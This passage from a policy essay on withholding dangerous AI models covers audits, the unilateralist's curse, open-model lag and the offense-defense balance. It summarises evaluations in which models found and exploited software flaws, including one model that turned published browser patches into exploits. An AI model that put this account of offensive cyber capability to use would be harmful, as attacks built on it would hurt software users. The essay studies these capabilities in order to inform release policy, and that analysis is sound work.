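The companies partly accept the point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for laws that require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. OpenAI wrote in June that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Both positions may be right, even though they suit companies that would like their competitors to face the same limits.

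An ideal reviewer would have the company's access and the board's independence. Anthropic's policy describes someone close to this. Its external reviewers must know how to test for dangerous abilities and must see almost everything. They must also have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone there, which is stricter than the conflict rules the NSABB seems to have worked under. But the review is mandatory only if the Trust asks for it, or if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the research-automation threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer publishes comments but has no vote.

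### Outside assessors and the laws of 2026

By late 2026 some outsiders were working inside the companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six people from METR have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto a report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR and three other organisations, and lets OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for delays.

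Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An embedded assessor can report what the company left out. But neither arrangement lets assessors stop a release, or order one if they think a company is withholding a model for commercial reasons.

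State laws mostly require companies to write down their rules and report serious incidents. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which makes a written threshold enforceable but may also encourage companies to promise less.

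In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. The document explains that the company's older Preparedness Framework may go beyond the law and define catastrophic risk differently. A release decision can therefore satisfy the law while breaking a voluntary promise, or the other way round.

The EU's AI Act goes further on paper, because it lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In the United States, the strongest intervention so far was the export order that took Fable 5 offline in June, which relied on a law meant for other purposes. The White House Accord of September is voluntary, and Amodei says it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

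None of these American measures specifies when a company should withhold one model from a family. Anthropic's own reporting rules also might not cover a model withheld purely because of its hacking skills. Its Risk Reports must cover all publicly deployed models, but an internal model only if it could add significantly to the risk of sabotage or runaway research.

### The unilateralist's curse

Better criteria may not solve the unilateralist's curse, the problem Lewis raised about the horsepox work. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that it arises even when everyone wants what is best for the world.

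Suppose five laboratories have similar models, and releasing one would do net harm of 10 units. The laboratories separately estimate the effect of release at −25, −18, −10, −4 and +7. The average, −10, is correct, and four laboratories hold back. The fifth thinks release would do good, so it releases its model, and the outcome is determined by the estimate furthest from the group's average.

The danger grows with the number of parties. If each of five laboratories has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten laboratories it is about 65%.

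Real laboratories read much of the same evidence, so their mistakes are probably not independent, and these figures may be too high. But they also have commercial reasons to be optimistic, which the model leaves out. The two Brown students who published their copy of GPT-2 are a fairly clear example of the curse, since other groups had made copies and kept them private. The students may still have been right to publish, because the curse applies only when release is harmful.

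Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should give weight to the others' views, for example by sharing evidence or accepting a group decision. A laboratory that is alone in wanting to release should take that as some evidence that it is mistaken.

The simplest group decision is a shared veto, under which nobody releases until everyone agrees. It would have prevented the harm in the example, but it can also block a useful release. If each of the five laboratories has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to such a release, the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 41%, and now the most pessimistic laboratory decides. A veto for each NSABB member would have kept Fouchier's paper out of *Science*, since six of the 18 voted against it. Competitors could also use a veto to keep a better product off the market.

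A majority vote does better on both counts. It goes wrong only if at least three of the five laboratories are wrong, and with the same 10% error rate, the chance of that is under 1%. That figure depends heavily on the mistakes being independent, so the laboratories would have to form their views before hearing one another's.

It also depends on everyone who can release the model accepting the result. When Anthropic discussed a pause in June, it conceded that a company that stopped alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Anthropic wanted an agreement among several well-resourced laboratories, with rules for starting and ending the pause and someone to oversee it. Such an agreement would have to include open-model developers such as Moonshot, because one outsider with similar weights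 could publish them regardless of how the others voted.

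## Whether withholding part reduces risk

Withholding a capability reduces risk only while the people who would misuse it cannot get it elsewhere. In most cases so far, withholding lasted weeks or months. The durations below run to December 2026.

| What was withheld | From | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk paper | May 2005 | Four weeks | The Academy's own decision |
| Methods and data of the bird flu papers | November 2011 | Five months for one, seven for the other | A second review, after plans for restricted sharing failed |
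| Type H toxin sequence | October 2013 | 14 months | Independent work by the FDA |
| Largest GPT-2 | February 2019 | Nearly nine months | OpenAI's own decision, after students had published a copy |
| First LLaMA weights | February 2023 | About a week | A leak |
| Llama 2 with 34 billion parameters | July 2023 | Five weeks | Meta's own decision to publish Code Llama at that size |
| Weights of the larger ESM3 models | June 2024 | Two and a half years so far | Still withheld |
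| Restricted data from the AI-designed protein study | October 2025 | 14 months so far | Still restricted |
| Mythos Preview's level of ability | April 2026 | Nine weeks | Anthropic's own decision, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 |
| GLM-5.3 weights | August 2026 | About two weeks | Z.ai's own schedule |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Never released | OpenAI released a successor in November |
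| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 13 days | Google's own decision |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro weights | October 2026 | 12 days | Moonshot's own schedule |
| Cryptography findings | December 2026 | Days so far | Still withheld |

The holders lifted most of these restrictions themselves, though sometimes after others had made them less useful, as the students did with their copy of GPT-2. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026, according to Epoch AI, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI did, however, sell GPT-5.5 with guardrails.

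Of the restrictions that have ended, the one on the type H sequence lasted longest, because other laboratories could not work out the sequence without the bacterium. AI developers rarely have such protection, because a rival can build a similar model with its own data and chips.

The shortest planned delays came from developers that intended to publish weights anyway. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai wanted the time to test and strengthen its safety controls. The weights appeared in late August, slightly ahead of schedule according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Moonshot's delay with K3.1 Pro was similar. Two weeks is enough for a developer to run more tests, but it leaves others very little time to repair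 their software.

### How quickly open models catch up

A hosted model's safeguards matter much less once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Epoch AI and AISI have both estimated how long it takes for such weights to be published.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, and in May 2026 that they were about four months behind. The May gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general ability, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was longer for hacking. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3, the best open model on that measure in October 2026, was six or seven months behind the best closed models.

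AISI's estimates for hacking moved the other way for a while. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI measures the lag by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a long simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking. By December AISI thought the gap had "broadly held".

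These estimates agree fairly well, but they depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen. Someone who relies on scores from public questions may therefore think a head start has ended when it has a few months left.

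An average score also may not show that a model lacks the most dangerous skill. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 and the top American models on 41 known flaws in the code that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 made partial progress on many of them but never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The American models reached it for an average of 20. Still, K3 completed the simulated attack on a small company network once in ten attempts, and the much stronger K3.1 Pro followed three months later.

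When progress speeds up, a fixed lag in months becomes a larger gap in ability. AISI measures hacking skill by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. Both rates are uncertain because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more. If open models follow the same curve six months late, they can handle tasks about 60% as long as frontier models can at the slower rate, and about 40% as long at the faster one. A six-month head start is then worth more at the faster rate, even though the models that attackers can download also improve faster.

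Frontier models were still improving quickly at the end of the year. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models could break into the hardest simulated network, where the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Withholding one dangerous model is hardly enough, because the company will soon have to decide whether to release a more capable one.

Open models are also cheap to use once they catch up. AISI estimated that a full run of its company-network attack costs about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched frontier models within a year. A restriction may therefore keep a capability from a lone amateur for longer than from a criminal group that can rent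 a server.

**The head start that Mythos Preview gave**

In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) stated that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and named GLM-5.3 as one that could build complete attacks by itself. Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models therefore lasted about four and a half months from the April announcement, less than Anthropic had expected at launch.

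Epoch AI's figures imply a longer lead. If GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind when it came out in August, it matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both assessments may be right, since Epoch AI combines many tests and Anthropic was describing one skill. By November, when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, an open model could match the later Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. The lead over open weights was therefore between four and a half and seven months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so had a reason to call Z.ai's model dangerous, but doing so meant admitting that its own lead had been short.

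**Copying through outputs**

A rival can shorten the lag by distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of doing this, but the accusations don't show how much distillation helped.

The Decoder suggested, plausibly, that distillation might explain why K3 was so far behind on exploiting flaws. If American companies block most answers about attacks, a rival that trains on their models' answers learns general programming but sees few attacks to imitate. Withholding a skill would then slow its spread even while the rest of the model was on sale. But Moonshot may not have trained K3 much for hacking, and its further training soon made the model much better at it. Blocking answers about attacks probably delays a developer that can train the skill itself by months at most.

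### What defenders can do with the time

A delay of a few months is useful if defenders can repair the weakness in that time, and much less useful if they can't. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worked out this idea in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, where they ask whether disclosing knowledge helps attackers more than defenders.

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have made the same discovery anyway, or if they lack the skill and equipment to use it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the result but unable to discover it. Who falls in the zone depends on what is published. Published weights mostly help people who cannot afford to train a model, and published code helps people who could not have written it from the paper. A new scientific insight is more useful to expert groups that were already close to it.

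Defenders gain from a disclosure if it tells them something new, enough of them work on a solution, and a solution exists that people can spread without great expense.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject one common argument for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By that standard, OpenAI should not have used the release of Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 to justify releasing gpt-oss. The principle is useful for writing a shared rule, because otherwise every laboratory can use another's release to excuse its own. It is less convincing as a guide for one laboratory that cannot bind the others, because withholding a model protects hardly anyone if the weights of an equivalent one are already public.

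**Software flaws**

The case for disclosure looks strongest in software. Developers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Someone else would probably have found the flaw anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think it reasonable to publish a flaw once the software's maker has had time to fix it.

Two things have weakened that case since 2020. Maintainers have struggled to keep up with the flaws that Mythos Preview found, so a patch may take much longer than a few weeks. A finished patch can also help attackers before it helps users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 was able to use Mozilla's published fixes to attack six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, before the updates reached users. This suggests that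 defenders should count a flaw as repaired only once users have installed the update.

Releasing a model that finds flaws also differs from disclosing one flaw, which gives a single maintainer one thing to fix. An openly released hacking model could give attackers flaws in thousands of programs at once, many of them unmaintained. So although software is fairly easy to repair, the argument for disclosing flaws does not apply to releasing the model, at least until maintainers have had a few months to make repairs.

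**Pathogens**

Defence is much slower in biology. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there is still no vaccine against HIV, so publishing how to make a virus that is equally hard to vaccinate against would do little for defenders. Discussing what AI can speed up, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that even a promising drug can take a decade to test. AI may propose candidate molecules quickly, but clinical trials still need volunteers and time.

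A five-month redaction ends long before a new medicine is ready. If defence depends on a new medicine, reviewers have to restrict the details for years or accept that the medicine will not be ready when the details are published. They can still have a good reason to publish if the details help in another way, as the NSABB's majority hoped the bird flu results would.

Some biological threats are easier to defend against. The US stockpile already held the antitoxin against botulinum toxin type H, and scientists only had to test it. A reviewer should therefore ask what countermeasure exists for the particular threat instead of assuming that no pathogen can be defended against.

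**AI misuse in general**

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more often than publishing software flaws does. AI can imitate people, and social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, are harder to change than software. They describe criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone.

That argument applies well to GPT-2 but less well to Mythos Preview, because that model exploits weaknesses in code. Detection is an alternative to repair, but running a detector everywhere may be expensive or intrusive.

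Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only security, and mostly deliberate misuse. A publication that makes attacks somewhat easier may still be worthwhile for its other benefits. They add that when the danger comes from a defect in the technology, researchers can delay publication until they have fixed the defect. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits that description.

### A worked example

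A simple sum can combine the length of a delay with what defenders do during it:

**Net gain = months of delay × monthly harm prevented × chance of no leak + lasting gains from repairs − benefits forgone**

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a company has a model that is very good at hacking. If the company sold it without safeguards, attackers would do 10 extra units of harm a month and honest customers would gain 6 units of benefit a month. The chance of a leak is 5% over three weeks, or about 30% over five months. For simplicity, this example assumes that withholding the model prevents no harm if it leaks.

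A rival publishes a similar model after five months. From then on, withholding prevents no harm, because attackers can use the rival's model. Withholding still loses 2 units of benefit a month, because a few customers need the company's own version. Trusted partners repair software while the model is restricted, and those repairs have lasting value only if they come before the rival's release.

| | Three weeks (0.7 months) | Five months | Two years |
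|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented if nothing leaks | 7 | 50 | 50 |
| After allowing for a leak | 6.65 | 35 | 35 |
| Lasting gains from repairs | +4 | +15 | +15 |
| Benefits forgone | −4.2 | −30 | −68 |
| **Net gain** | **+6.45** | **+20** | **−18** |

The three-week delay is worthwhile, and the repairs account for most of the gain. Without them, the delay would gain only 2.45 units, and if the monthly harm were also half as large, it would lose about 0.9 units. The four-week pause before the milk paper may have been a case like this, because nobody planned any repairs for that time.

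The two-year delay loses 18 units because the company keeps withholding the model for 19 months after the rival's release. Stopping at five months would have gained 20. The running total stays positive until about month 15, so a company that asked only whether withholding had done good overall could continue for ten months with no benefit to anyone. It is better to ask whether withholding for another month would do more good than harm.

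A long delay can be worthwhile in other circumstances. Suppose that no rival appears, very few people need the withheld detail, and the delay forgoes only 1 unit of benefit a month. With a 30% chance of a leak over the two years and no repairs, the gain is 24 × 10 × 0.7 − 24, or 144 units. A gene sequence that only a few laboratories could work out might meet these conditions, provided the researchers who need it can get it.

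The monthly harm is the hardest number to estimate. Ten units a month could mean a steady series of small thefts or a 1% chance each month of a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. Both count equally in the formula, but someone particularly worried about disasters would want to give the second more weight.

### Objections to withholding

**The announcement tells rivals what is possible**

A developer that announces a dangerous capability but withholds the model still tells its rivals that such a model is possible. Redacted versions of the bird flu papers would similarly have shown other researchers that the virus could be made to spread between mammals.

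Events after April 2026 offer some support for this objection. Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 for security skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the company's wider aim was a better programming agent. Z.ai announced the model four months after Mythos Preview, which is consistent with imitation. But GPT-5.5 came out far too soon after Anthropic's announcement to be a response to it. Models had also been getting better at hacking for more than a year, so Z.ai could have expected the trend to continue without that announcement.

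The objection is more serious when the result surprises experts. Mathematicians who learn that a trusted encryption method has a weakness know where to look, and may look much harder. Anthropic and OpenAI reduced this danger by not naming the algorithm, though Matthew Prince's public advice about RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography was a fairly good hint about which it was.

Silence can also leave defenders unprepared. Shevlane and Dafoe count "sounding the alarm" as a benefit of disclosure if defenders were unaware of the problem. Organisations needed some warning to start replacing their encryption sooner. A sensible compromise is to announce what defenders should do and include only the details they need to do it.

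**The released models may supply most of the capability**

Withholding a model achieves little if the models on sale can already do nearly everything it can. The hacking scores in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* seem at first to support this objection. On AISI's expert tasks, Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 both scored roughly three-quarters as high as Mythos Preview.

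But an attacker needs to finish the attack, and a model with three-quarters of the score may be unable to do that. In Anthropic's Firefox test, even the newer Opus 4.8 produced working attacks far less often than Mythos Preview. The released models supplied much of the ability to find flaws but very little of the ability to exploit them. The objection was stronger for GPT-2, since readers found text from the second-largest model almost as credible as text from the largest.

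Before deciding, a developer can check whether withholding one model would reduce risk by testing the released models in the family on the last difficult step of the feared misuse. If those models can already do that step, the developer should probably release the withheld model or restrict the others too.

**Restriction concentrates power**

A company that withholds a model chooses who else may use it, and everyone else has to defend themselves with something weaker. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's test models broke into its systems. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

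Papadatos, who opposes publishing models with dangerous abilities, told The Next Web that this was overstated. He said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both have a point. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who could use an open model during an attack, but most hospitals don't, and an open release would probably help the gang sooner than it helped the hospitals.

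The Hugging Face case is good evidence against permanently withholding capable models from the public, but weaker evidence against delaying their release, because GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models and was still useful for defence. A published end date for the delay would limit how long one company could keep the advantage. It would also help if someone outside the company admitted users and heard appeals, as IBBIS does for the protein data.

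These measures would not remove the advantage of the company's own staff, who can use the model throughout. If they use it to build the next model, even a short delay in public access could extend the company's lead.

### Why a lack of visible misuse proves little

If several months pass without a known disaster, it can seem that a withheld or newly released model was never very dangerous. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out with open weights in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month with little visible damage. He expected attacks to accelerate but did not expect a sudden change.

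Within weeks, a wave of newly disclosed critical flaws and reports of hacks led people to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs. He deserves credit for making a prediction that events could test, but a month was too short a test. October doesn't settle the question either, because defenders find many of the disclosed flaws, and more disclosures do not necessarily mean more attacks.

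Attackers may also not have needed the new capability yet. In September, Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that criminals were using AI to improve phishing messages and copy websites, but that attacks on previously unknown flaws had not increased. He guessed that exploiting flaws known for years was still profitable enough. If defenders fix those flaws, criminals may turn to models that can find new ones.

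The risk of a rare disaster is even harder to judge from a quiet period. Suppose a release creates a 1% chance of disaster each month. There would still be a 95% chance of five months passing without one. Someone who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that this danger was real should still think, after five quiet months, that the chance is about 49%.

A lack of reported misuse after a developer withholds a model does not show that withholding it prevented misuse. As with GPT-2, perhaps nobody wanted to misuse the model. Victims also often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, let alone which model.

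Researchers could learn more by comparing programs that Glasswing partners had repaired with similar programs outside the project, to see which suffered more attacks after GLM-5.3 became available. They would have to account for Anthropic having chosen the most important software, which attackers also prefer. They would also need to know how many users had installed the patches.
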